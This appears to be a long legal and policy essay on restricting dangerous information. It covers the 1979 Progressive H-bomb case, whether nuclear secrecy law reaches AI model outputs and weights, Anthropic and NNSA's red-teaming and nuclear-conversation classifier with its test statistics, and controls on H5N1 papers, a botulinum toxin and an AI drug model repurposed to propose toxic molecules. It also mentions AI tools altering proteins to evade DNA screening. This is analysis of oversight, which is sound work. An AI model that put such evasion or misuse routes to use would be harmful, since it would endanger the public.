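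The defence's experts had similar trouble. Five of the physicists who gave statements for the defence could not legally read the article they were defending. The Justice Department had refused to clear three of them before the March 26 hearing, and the other two had refused clearance on principle. Much of one statement by Kidder went into the court's secret file. In May 1979 the magazine printed excerpts from both sides' sworn statements, *The United States vs. The Progressive*, with gaps where the government had deleted words. One government witness admitted to having no scientific training and to being unable to assess the article's disclosures personally.

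Secrecy made it harder for the defence to argue and for the judge to find out who was right. The American Civil Liberties Union suggested that Judge Warren appoint independent experts, but he declined because he thought they would only add to the conflicting opinions. He also held no hearing at which lawyers could cross-examine the witnesses. He therefore had to decide a technical question on which two groups of distinguished scientists disagreed, while one side controlled who could see the evidence.

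### How the lawsuit confirmed the article

Before the lawsuit, outsiders had no good way to tell whether Morland was right. DeVolpi and colleagues found his general layout reasonable when they read the draft, but they could not say how closely it matched a real weapon. They thought the material had almost no value to another country without official verification. The government then supplied that verification in public affidavits stating that he had the essentials right. Postol was so concerned about one affidavit that he got the department's head of classification out of bed at midnight on a weekend.

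The Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain about the government's own breach of security. Glenn's committee forwarded their letter to the Department of Energy, which classified it. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed it anyway.

Morland also gathered from the case that errors in his article had become important to the argument, so he began a list of corrections. He drew on a report in the *Economist*, an anonymous envelope from the Naval Research Laboratory, the report from the Los Alamos library and, eventually, the court's own released papers. The magazine published a full page of corrections one month after the article, which gave the public a more accurate description than the one the government had sued to stop.

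The early Atomic Energy Commission avoided this problem with a "no comment" policy, which *H-bomb headaches* (Wellerstein, 2015) describes. The Commission might privately appeal to an editor's patriotism, but it generally did not threaten outsiders with prosecution. Its reason was the same as for today's rule against confirming suspected secrets. In 1950 *Scientific American* ran an article on the hydrogen bomb by a physicist with no connection to weapons work. When Bethe wrote the next one, the Commission had several passages deleted, although the magazine had published some of the same basic information a month earlier. The information was more revealing coming from Bethe because it was a clue to what government scientists had found, while the first author was only guessing.

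Bethe saw the limits of staying silent and asked Kidder whether the government should let people publish any major military secret for fear of drawing attention to it. Kidder replied that it should not if the information was both major and secret. But he added that if the government lost this case, it would have done better to allow publication without comment. This advice is hard to follow because officials have to decide whether to sue before they know whether they will win.

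### Hansen's letter and the government's retreat

Morland later recalled that early observers thought the government could not lose. An injunction against one magazine did not stop other people from working out the same idea. Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, had run a hydrogen bomb design contest as a hobby. The first entry that the Department of Energy classified would win. In August 1979 he wrote to Senator Charles Percy, setting out what he had deduced from public information. He also asked why the government had not prosecuted prominent insiders who, he claimed, had revealed sensitive information.

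The department classified the letter and obtained a court order to keep the *Daily Californian* from printing it. The *Madison Press Connection*, a newspaper in *The Progressive*'s home town, published it on September 16. The *Chicago Tribune* had already told the government it intended to print parts of the letter and challenged officials to stop it.

Hansen had not seen Morland's article, so a second amateur had reached at least part of the suppressed idea while the first was still under a court order. But the lawsuit had helped to produce this rediscovery, which then ended the case. Hansen's drawing cited a newspaper story about the Los Alamos library report that the American Civil Liberties Union's researcher had found during the litigation.

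The government announced that Hansen's letter had made its case moot. This was a poor reason, because by Morland's account the letter contained obvious errors that his article did not. If his article was as dangerous as cabinet secretaries had sworn, a less accurate description in a local newspaper did not make it safe. Wellerstein thinks the government was plainly trying to end the case before it got a bad ruling. The appeal court had heard arguments only days earlier, and by then the government was claiming that the First Amendment does not protect technical information.

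*The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

### What the courts left open

The law report of the appeal, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, 1979), lists the case details and the decision, "DISMISSED", without giving reasons. The only reasoned rulings therefore come from one trial judge at a preliminary stage, when the government had to show a reasonable likelihood of winning. Zhang and Henderson describe the March decision as not binding. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc.*, an entry in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, writes that it "continues to provide precedent" for decisions about classification. These views are compatible, because a later judge may find Warren's reasoning persuasive without having to follow it.

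The case did not settle when private information becomes secret, either. Days before the injunction, the lawyer James Goodale (1979) pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* that, under the government's theory, it did not matter whether anyone had classified or leaked the information. Warren's findings lean towards that theory, since he wrote that the data "has not been declassified and remains classified". But two senior officials had reviewed the article and identified Restricted Data in it before the government sued, so Warren never had to decide whether the information was already secret when Morland finished writing. He also wrote that he would have granted the injunction even without the Act, so the born-secret rule was not strictly necessary to his decision.

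The government kept the rule intact by dropping the case. An agency that can drop a case whenever it expects to lose can keep a legally doubtful power for a long time, and few small magazines would choose to go through six months of litigation to test it.

### Competing lessons

Morland regards the affair as a success for free speech. He used the corrected diagram to link the bomb's components to the companies that made them, and he credits activists with driving those companies out of the business within a few years and closing the Rocky Flats weapons plant near Denver. Others doubt that the article achieved much. Journalists were bored when Morland presented the secret at a press conference. Wellerstein reports that many of Morland's allies thought the article rash, and that a former arms control official argued that it increased neither public scrutiny of nuclear weapons nor pressure for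 arms control.

Defenders of the government's position can accept this history and still want secrecy. Bethe granted that a hydrogen bomb takes much more than an idea, but he believed in "defense in depth", with secrecy as the first line for as long as it held. His favourite evidence was France, which by his reckoning took ten years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb despite having competent scientists and a strong desire to succeed. Kidder objected that the delay might have had other causes. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), Wellerstein says the best argument for secrecy is that it may slow a country down and allow time for diplomacy, even if it cannot stop the country. He doesn't consider the argument crazy, but says evidence for it is hard to establish.

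He concludes that information was not the main obstacle. If one outsider with little scientific training could work out the idea, a government with a nuclear program could too, but it would still need fission weapons, materials, experienced people and a huge industry. With the possible exception of Israel, no further country developed a hydrogen bomb between Morland's article and the end of the Cold War. This counts against the judge's finding of immediate damage, though it does not prove that publication was harmless, since few countries may have wanted a hydrogen bomb.

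The reassuring part of this history depends on the bomb being hard to build. A country that read Morland's article still had years of work ahead, during which other governments could notice and respond. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that computer virus code is different because the code is already the finished technology. Someone who obtains working virus code can use it the same day.

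## Whether the nuclear rule reaches the output of an AI model

If an AI model correctly works out an undisclosed feature of a nuclear weapon, its answer is probably Restricted Data, but it is much less clear who, if anyone, would have broken the law. Zhang and Henderson, who study AI and law at Princeton University, argue that the Atomic Energy Act could cover the answers of AI models and perhaps the weights of open ones. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone can download those of an open model.) Some steps of their argument fit the statute well, and others would need a sympathetic judge.

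### Answers built from public sources

Zhang and Henderson start from the government's theory in the *Progressive* case, that public facts can become secret when somebody first puts them together. A model trained on public text could combine such facts as Morland did, for anyone who asks. Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability even if every fact used was public.

The statute supports the view that an AI model's answer could be secret, because its definition makes no exception for facts from a library. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how the US government could restrict dangerous AI research, Mark and Scher (2025) also read the statute as covering data that does not come from the government.

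"High chance" is too strong, though. The *Progressive* ruling was only a preliminary injunction and held nobody liable. Most of what a chatbot writes about nuclear physics repeats material that officials released long ago. The argument is strongest for an unusual answer that adds something new or combines known facts in a revealing way. Zhang and Henderson expected such answers to become more likely as models approached the ability of an undergraduate physicist like Phillips, and models have since gone well past that level.

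### Whether a wrong answer counts as data

A model can also write a fluent weapon design that is nonsense. The text of the law does little to settle whether the rule covers such a design. The Department of Energy's web page *Restricted Data* gives two versions of the definition, one beginning "all information" and the other "all data", and neither requires the information to be true. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section directs readers to find Congress's intent in the words of the definitions, which makes it harder to add a truth requirement that Congress left out.

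On the other hand, "data" ordinarily suggests facts. The department may classify something new only if its release would pose an undue risk, and releasing a design that cannot work rarely would. A completely false answer is therefore probably not Restricted Data in practice. A half-right answer could be, since in 1979 officials sued over Morland's article despite its errors and classified Hansen's letter, which had more errors.

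Officials also have a reason to restrict incorrect designs. If they restricted only correct ones, each restriction would confirm that a design was correct. It is safer for them to restrict anything plausible, which could mean protecting a large amount of incorrect AI output.

The developer usually cannot tell the difference. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a critical report on AI companies' involvement in nuclear power, warns that even experts struggle to review convincing text with subtle errors. The warning concerns reactor licensing, but the problem is worse for weapons, because an expert who spotted the error could not tell an uncleared developer about it.

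### Who communicates when a model answers

Creating Restricted Data is not in itself one of the Act's disclosure offences, which concern what people do with it. Four of these offences matter most for AI:

| Offence | Who can commit it | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communicating the data with intent | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
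| Communicating the data with reason to believe | Anyone | Reason to believe the data will be used for either purpose | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring the data | Anyone | The same intent as in the first row | Life in prison |
| Disclosing the data to someone unauthorized | Current and former federal employees, contractors and licensees, among others | Knowing disclosure, with reason to believe that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorized | A $12,500 fine |

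The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* section applies to whoever has access to or control over information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data" and communicates it to "any individual or person". If a model outputs such information, the developer is the obvious candidate for liability, since a court can't imprison a model. One loosely worded passage in Zhang and Henderson suggests that the model itself would be liable. A Department of Energy regulation reproduced by FindLaw counts corporations as persons, although that regulation deals with permits.

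A developer could reply that the user asked for the answer and that nobody at the company knew it existed. This is a decent defence for an ordinary chatbot, whose developer cannot read every conversation. It is weaker if testers had already seen the same answer and the company released the model anyway. The user commits a crime by acquiring the data, or trying to, only with the intent in the table. The offence covers a spy who asks for a secret but not a curious student who stumbles on one.

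In automated red-teaming, both sides of the exchange are often software. Read literally, the offence of communicating requires an individual or other legal person to receive the data, so no communication occurs in law while the programs exchange text on the company's own server. The first communication probably occurs when an engineer opens the log or sends it to another company for grading. An answer could therefore be secret from the moment it is created, hours before anyone could commit a crime by passing it on.

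Zhang and Henderson's summary leaves out the offence in the last row. It appears in the U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data* pages and requires no intention or expectation of harm. It could matter to the largest AI companies because they are government contractors. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025 (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The offence does not require the data to come from the contract, but it covers only knowing disclosure, and the fine would be very small for a company of that size.

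### Whether weights can be secret

Zhang and Henderson go further with open models. They suggest that if the public can retrieve nuclear information from a model's weights, the model, or perhaps only the weights responsible for that information, may be "born secret" from the moment training put the information there. If a developer keeps the weights private and filters the answers, only the answers might be secret.

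The statute doesn't support this distinction very well. The definition of Restricted Data does not depend on how well the information is protected, whether by a safe or by a model's filter. If an open model's weights contain a secret, so did the private copies that engineers handled for months before the release. The distinction makes more sense as a point about communication, because a developer who publishes weights gives strangers everything in them at once.

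Guerra and Khlaaf argue that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data will embed representations of it in its weights, which outsiders may then be able to extract. That is a good reason to treat such a model as secret. But a model trained only on public text may contain no secret and still work one out on request. A capable physicist can do the same, and nobody would call the physicist's brain Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson recognize part of this difficulty. They want the government to evaluate both open models that may contain nuclear information and research systems that could reconstruct it by using tools.

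### Published warnings as evidence of knowledge

To convict a developer of the second offence in the table, prosecutors would have to show that it had reason to believe the data would be used for harm or for a foreign nation's advantage. Zhang and Henderson think developers' own warnings may provide that evidence. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic repeated an earlier warning that advanced models might soon pose real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and added that such risks were now substantially closer. Judge Warren inferred the editors' "reason to believe" from the danger of the article, and a later judge could draw the same inference about a company that had predicted the danger.

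The argument is weakest at this step because the statute refers to a belief that "such data will be utilized" for harm, and a forecast about models in general isn't about any particular data. The argument would also discourage testing and disclosure, since a company that tested its models and published its concerns would be easier to convict than one that never tested them. A specific official warning about a particular model would be much better evidence of the required belief.

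The case is stronger against someone who publishes weights they know contain a secret, because anyone who makes a file public has good reason to expect foreign governments to download it. An advantage to "any foreign nation" is enough, even without injury to the United States.

### Subpoenas, injunctions and state law

Zhang and Henderson write that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, could subpoena a developer suspected of disclosing nuclear secrets through a model. Officials hardly need a subpoena to query a public chatbot, so the power would be more useful for unreleased models and stored logs.

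The Attorney General would do best to seek an injunction just before an open model is released, because nobody can recall the weights once other people have copied them. Warren's comparison of a reversible mistake with an irreversible one would apply with some force. But the lawsuit would also reveal which model had produced correct physics. The government could also expect a constitutional challenge, since Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but that restricting an open release would still be an administrative prior restraint.

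California's SB 1047, a bill that failed in 2024, would have made developers liable for mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that their models helped create. Zhang and Henderson write that the Atomic Energy Act has no savings clause, a provision that preserves state powers. Federal law may therefore already have displaced state rules on nuclear information, a result lawyers call field pre-emption.

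Even if they are right, the biological and chemical parts of such a bill would survive. A liability rule also differs from a secrecy rule because it makes a company pay after a disaster. Still, there is a practical reason to leave the nuclear part to the federal government. The California bill concerned information that was new or not public, and a state court would have struggled to decide what was public because the officials who knew could not comment.

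Zhang and Henderson end by doubting whether secrecy is the right tool. They suggest that if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments might do better to intervene at later stages than to restrict information.

### A nuclear filter built without the secrets

While these questions remain open, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, have found a way around them. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in November 2024 that NNSA staff had been testing Anthropic's Claude models since April in a Top Secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model. Any secret Claude produced there would have been in a protected place from the start, so neither party has to argue about when the secrecy began.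 But Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so the public does not know whether Claude produced any secrets.

The US government is expanding its secure computing. NNSA (2026) announced in June a cloud environment for Secret/Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services. But most people use Claude outside such systems, and Anthropic needed something it could run on ordinary conversations. In August 2025 it announced a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear conversations into concerning and benign. Anthropic describes how the two organizations built it:

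1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in the secure environment.
2. NNSA drew on that work to write a list of risk indicators, at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test prompts, some harmful and some benign, and ran them through the classifier.
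5. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

With artificial prompts, NNSA did not have to reveal secrets and Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' conversations. The company needed to know what a worrying conversation looks like, which does not require knowing the correct answer to the question. Similarly, a pharmacist can report suspicious purchases from a police list without learning how to make the drug.

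In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Those percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If there were 300, about 220 were harmful and about 80 were benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

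That is a good result, but 80 benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of benign conversations would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of the 80. In a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics, a 1% error rate would produce 10,000 false alarms. The test prompts were also clearer than real conversations. When Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) appeared, the classifier was running on a limited share of Claude's traffic, and Anthropic found that it had wrongly flagged some discussions of events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these discussions as harmless.

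Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught deliberately harmful prompts sent to Claude by the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. The company planned to share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Wider use would help, but a list of indicators reveals what worries the government, and each additional company that receives the list increases the risk of a leak.

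The classifier sorts conversations by what they appear to be about, much as a presumptive restriction would. Anthropic cannot use it to determine whether a particular answer, even a flagged one, is Restricted Data.

### Khlaaf's objections

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has none to protect.

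Khlaaf's premise is too strong. Hansen and the young physicists of the Nth Country Experiment had no access to secrets either, and the government classified what they wrote. A model could also save an attacker time by organizing public material. Anthropic's August report makes part of this argument when it presents the work as a precaution for models that are becoming more capable. But Khlaaf has a point about the evidence. The success Anthropic describes came from its own testers, and it shows that the classifier can detect harmful questions, not whether Claude could have answered them. NNSA may know whether Claude could, but its findings are secret.

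Khlaaf and Guerra together make a different criticism that is harder to answer. They argue that AI companies lack the expertise to classify nuclear secrets or manage their misuse, and that attackers can bypass any safeguards built into a model. They especially worry about projects that would give companies sensitive nuclear data. The arrangement with NNSA avoids much of that danger by leaving the secrets and the expert judgement with the government, but it also makes the company depend on the government's continued cooperation.

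That cooperation came into doubt on February 27, 2026, when President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The dispute was over the company's limits on military use and surveillance, not the classifier. Even so, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. The outcome does not seem to be public. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA, but it would have trouble updating the indicators or checking new versions against them.

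### Rules for the department's staff, and none for developers

The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy approved on December 29, 2025, warns that generative AI tools may produce "controlled information", a broader category than nuclear secrets. If they do, the department's staff must follow its existing procedures for spillage, the escape of controlled data onto a system not approved to hold it.

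The policy is stricter about what staff put into a tool. If they are unsure whether information is classified, they must consult a trained classifier or another classification expert before entering it. They must also consider prompts together, since several harmless ones can add up to something sensitive. The policy does not require them to consult anyone about a suspicious answer. This is understandable, because staff can ask before typing, but a secret in an answer is already on the screen and probably on a server. However, the spillage procedures help only if somebody recognizes the secret.

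The policy does not cover basic or applied research, or AI that is part of a national security system. It therefore excludes much of the work most likely to produce a new nuclear secret, although the department's ordinary classification rules still apply to that work.

Private developers are outside the policy too. There seems to be no public guidance from 2026 on what they should do with a suspected nuclear secret, though guidance may exist that is hard to find or that officials share privately. Zhang and Henderson had asked for clear thresholds and a formal way for developers to approach the government, because informal conversations might work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones.

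A small company whose test produces a plausible weapon design can submit the text for review under Part 1045, but section 1045.90 sets no deadline for the Secretary to rule on private information. Until the Secretary rules, the company has to decide whether to keep the file and who may open it, and find out whether the cloud provider's backup has already copied it.

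## How biology has decided which dangerous results to publish

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. A scientist who works out how to make a virus more dangerous may write it down, talk about it and send it to a journal, unless she works for a government that has classified the subject. Control is limited and comes mostly from funders, who can attach conditions to their money, and editors, who can reject a manuscript. Funders act before an experiment begins and editors after it has finished, so neither has much control over a result in the months between.

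Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, gave a short history of this arrangement at a 2025 workshop on sharing computational biology. The National Academies, private bodies that advise the US government on science, summarize her talk in *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025). In 1982 one of their committees considered whether published American physics was helping Soviet missile builders. It concluded that open scientific achievement protected the country better than secrecy. After someone mailed anthrax to American offices in 2001, another committee listed seven kinds of biological experiment that deserved caution. The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could advise on such work but not forbid it.

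### The bird flu papers

The board's hardest case came in the autumn of 2011. Two teams had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted his results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had sent his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had partly funded both. H5N1 seldom infected people and did not spread easily among them, but it had killed more than half of the nearly 600 patients known to have caught it since 2003.

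The government asked the board to review the manuscripts, and in December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let somebody repeat the work. The board had never before recommended leaving out such details. The journals were willing to consider it, but *Science* wanted a written plan for getting the missing details to scientists with a good reason to see them, such as those watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds.

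In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, many of them flu specialists, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts. This time it voted 18 to 0 to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

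The board had some good reasons for changing its mind. Fouchier had made it clear that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, although many people had assumed from early reports that it had. Members had also heard more about how the details could help surveillance. But Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH in a letter that soon leaked. He thought officials had chosen the agenda and the speakers to get the result they wanted.

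It is hard to say who was right. Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm, but this is weak evidence, since anyone who tried would have needed a good laboratory and a lot of skill. At the workshop, Gronvall blamed barriers to research for how little scientists know about the H5N1 now circulating in birds and cows. That may be true, but both papers appeared in full, so most of this gap in knowledge must come from limits on experiments rather than on publication.

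### Why nobody built a restricted list

The December 2011 recommendation depended on a system that did not exist, in which somebody would hold the complete papers, decide which scientists in dozens of countries could see them, and deal with any who passed them on. The Geneva group accepted that such a system might be useful one day, but doubted that anybody could set one up in time for these two papers.

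American law made it harder to withhold details from a paper while sharing them with the scientists who needed them. US export rules exempt research that scientists are free to publish, so details cut from a paper could lose the exemption, and a laboratory might then need a licence to show them to a colleague abroad. Anyone could also request the government's copies under the Freedom of Information Act. Classifying the details would have let the government refuse such requests, but many of the scientists who most needed them were foreigners without US security clearances.

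By March, the board could realistically choose only between publishing everything and publishing a version that kept the details from surveillance laboratories as well as attackers. Unsurprisingly, a majority chose to publish everything. The members might have voted differently if a trusted body had already been keeping a list of who could receive the details. The Paraphrase Project had an advantage because it arranged conditional access to its data before its paper came out.

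### An export licence for a manuscript

The Dutch government told Fouchier that his manuscript contained technology covered by European Union export controls, so he needed a licence to send the revised version to *Science* in Washington. He first said he would not apply, although publishing without a licence could have meant prison. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on April 27, 2012.

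Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway, because it wanted to know whether its scientists would need permission for papers like this in future. The hospital argued that the work fell under exemptions in the European rules for "basic scientific research" and for information already "in the public domain". In September 2013 a court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It found that the team had a practical aim, to learn how the virus could become airborne, and had made new choices in combining published methods, so the result was not already public. The second finding is close to the US government's argument in the *Progressive* case that a combination of public facts can be secret.

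In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside without deciding who was right. Erasmus already had its licence, so in the court's view it no longer had a legal interest in the outcome. The Dutch government, like the American one in 1979, was left with a power that no higher court had confirmed or rejected.

Still, the Dutch claim was much milder than a born-secret rule. Fouchier was free to do the experiment, keep the results and discuss them with colleagues in Rotterdam. The licence was only for sending the paper out of the European Union. He had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and had sent *Science* the first version of the manuscript months before anybody mentioned a licence.

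### A toxin with an antidote

In 2013 a journal did withhold the crucial details of a discovery, with much less fuss. Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a baby with botulism. It would have been the first new type in about 40 years, and in their tests the available antitoxins did not work well against it. Researchers normally put the gene sequence of a new toxin in a public database. After consulting federal agencies, Barash and Arnon decided to hold the sequence back until somebody developed a treatment, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published their report without it.

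The decision was simple to carry out, and everyone knew what would end the restriction. But the premise that no treatment existed was wrong. In 2015, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published tests showing that the toxin resembled a hybrid of two known types and was neutralized by an antitoxin already available at the time of the decision.

Barash and Arnon had reason to withhold the sequence. Their own tests supported their alarming claim, and botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known. But without the sequence, other laboratories had more difficulty checking the claim. Restricting something after a first assessment generally carries this risk, because it can keep the evidence from the people most likely to find a mistake. It helps to name someone who must repeat the assessment.

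### Forty thousand molecules in under six hours

The flu viruses and the toxin existed in a laboratory before anyone argued about publishing them, but *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) described molecules that existed only as a list on a computer.

Sean Ekins, one of the four authors, runs Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina that uses AI to look for new drugs. A Swiss government laboratory in Spiez that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons had invited the company to a conference on how new technology could be misused. The company's model normally avoids molecules it predicts to be poisonous, but for this exercise the team had it look for them. In less than six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX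 and other known chemical weapons, along with many unfamiliar molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

The team did not make any of the molecules or check whether anybody could. The list therefore mixed a few chemicals that certainly work, because governments have made and tested them, with thousands whose effects are only predicted. The model's rediscovery of VX suggests it was searching in the right area, but does not show how many of the others are dangerous.

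It is unclear whether the authors erased the files. They write that they could easily erase the molecules but "cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them". They had told the Spiez conference about the work, and two of them came from outside the company: Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological weapons policy at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi, who worked at the Spiez laboratory.

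Ekins told the workshop that he had no training in dual-use research (research that could be used for both good and harm) and had done no risk assessment. "I own my own company, so I am the oversight," he said. According to the National Academies' summary of his talk, the article went online unintentionally, despite earlier reviews and attempts to censor it, and stayed freely available for a month. It attracted journalists, government agencies, and people who wanted his help to design chemical weapons, which he refused to give. Ekins said he would probably not have published the work if he had foreseen the consequences.

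Those requests are good evidence for Bostrom's attention hazard. The people who wrote to Ekins did not have the list and may not have needed it, because they had learned from the article that such a list was easy to produce and who had produced one. Restricting the 40,000 molecules from creation would have protected the file but would not have kept people from learning this. Asking Ekins before the run what he planned to do with the results would probably have helped more. He and his co-authors came to a similar view. In a 2023 follow-up paper, they advised scientists to consult ethics and AI experts, train people in dual-use problems, and accept oversight, including from themselves.

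### US policy up to 2025

The US government had been building its own oversight system since the flu dispute. On March 29, 2012, the day the board began its second H5N1 meeting, the government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to find risky projects among the life-sciences research they fund. A companion policy, announced in the Federal Register (2014), gave universities and other funded institutions a similar duty. Both policies covered experiments with particular germs and toxins.

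In May 2024, a new policy combined these rules with those on potential pandemic viruses. COGR, an association of American research institutions, warned that it "vastly expands" the number of agents and experiments that need review. The policy was less strict about computational work. Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-chaired the 2025 workshop, cited it as one place where officials had raised the need for voluntary guidance on computer models in biology.

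The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days. The replacement took more than 14 months. The order also stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a germ or toxin new or stronger harmful properties. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) followed two days after the order. In June, NIH told the scientists it funds which projects they had to report and which it would suspend or terminate. The University of Maine explained these requirements to its staff in *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025).

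### What the July 2026 policy covers

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) bans federal funding for research that would make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, if the results could seriously harm society. A single independent body reviews projects that only might have such a result, and should finish within 90 days where practicable. Scientists who unexpectedly find that their work may fall under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

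The policy applies to computational (in silico) research when a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent designed on a computer. It does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even when scientists use it to design novel forms of biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. An entity of concern is, roughly, anyone doing research in a country the government distrusts, or a distrusted institution or person working elsewhere outside the United States.

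| Project | What the July 2026 policy does |
| --- | --- |
| A US university designs a more dangerous virus on a computer and keeps the file | Does not prohibit it |
| The same university applies for a federal grant to make the virus | Bans the funding, or sends the proposal for review if the danger is only possible |
| A laboratory in a country of concern wants US money to design the virus | Bans the funding |
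| A US company with no federal funding designs the virus and makes it | "Strongly" encourages equivalent oversight, and warns that failure may affect future funding |

The university in the first row still has some duties. The policy counts bioinformatics as life-sciences research, and institutions with federal funding must check all such research against its definitions and avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. An "information hazard" can count as one of the serious harms that bring a project under the ban. But the policy gives no clear instruction on how to store a dangerous design, or who may see it, while it is still only a design.

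It is just as relaxed about publication. Journals "should consider" having a review procedure, and authors have to describe their precautions in a cover letter only if the journal advises them to identify such work there. A government web page, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, adds that officials do not intend the policy to impede anyone from conducting or publishing basic or applied research. (ASPR is the part of the health department that prepares for emergencies.)

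The policy would not cover the molecules that Ekins's company designed, even if somebody applied for a grant to make them. The policy covers germs and toxins that come from living things, and VX is a synthetic chemical. Chemical weapons fall under other laws, which are mostly about making and possessing them.

### Still waiting for guidance

The policy gives agencies two different deadlines for publishing implementation guidance. The deadline is 180 days in one passage, which would be January 16, 2027, and 120 days in another, which was November 17, 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, uses the 120-day deadline.

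NIH seems to have missed it. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of federal rule changes, still had the policy on its watchlist, with no NIH guidance and potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects still paused. Other agencies may have moved faster, but there is no sign of their guidance either. The promised White House group on AI and biology, which is supposed to monitor computational work, does not seem to have published anything yet.

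For now, the delay further widens the gap between the two kinds of research. Scientists whose laboratory projects NIH has flagged must wait for guidance and a review body, while those who design viruses on a computer can continue.

### Is the laboratory the right place for the line?

The best reason not to restrict computer designs is that most of them are only guesses. Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology told the workshop that designs are hypotheses, and that they become a concern as biological agents only when somebody makes them. She pointed out that scientists use the same methods to design vaccines and antibodies, so a ban would also slow the response to an outbreak. Gronvall added that it is nearly impossible to predict how a design will perform in the laboratory. An official reviewing every design would therefore mostly be guessing which ones were dangerous.

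There is also the practical argument that anyone who wants to turn a design into a living thing usually needs to buy DNA, and the supplier can check the order. Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make these checks mandatory. NIH has told the researchers it funds to buy only from suppliers that follow the new national screening policy, but they have until July 2027 to comply. But James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told the workshop that AI tools could alter proteins enough to get past some screening systems.

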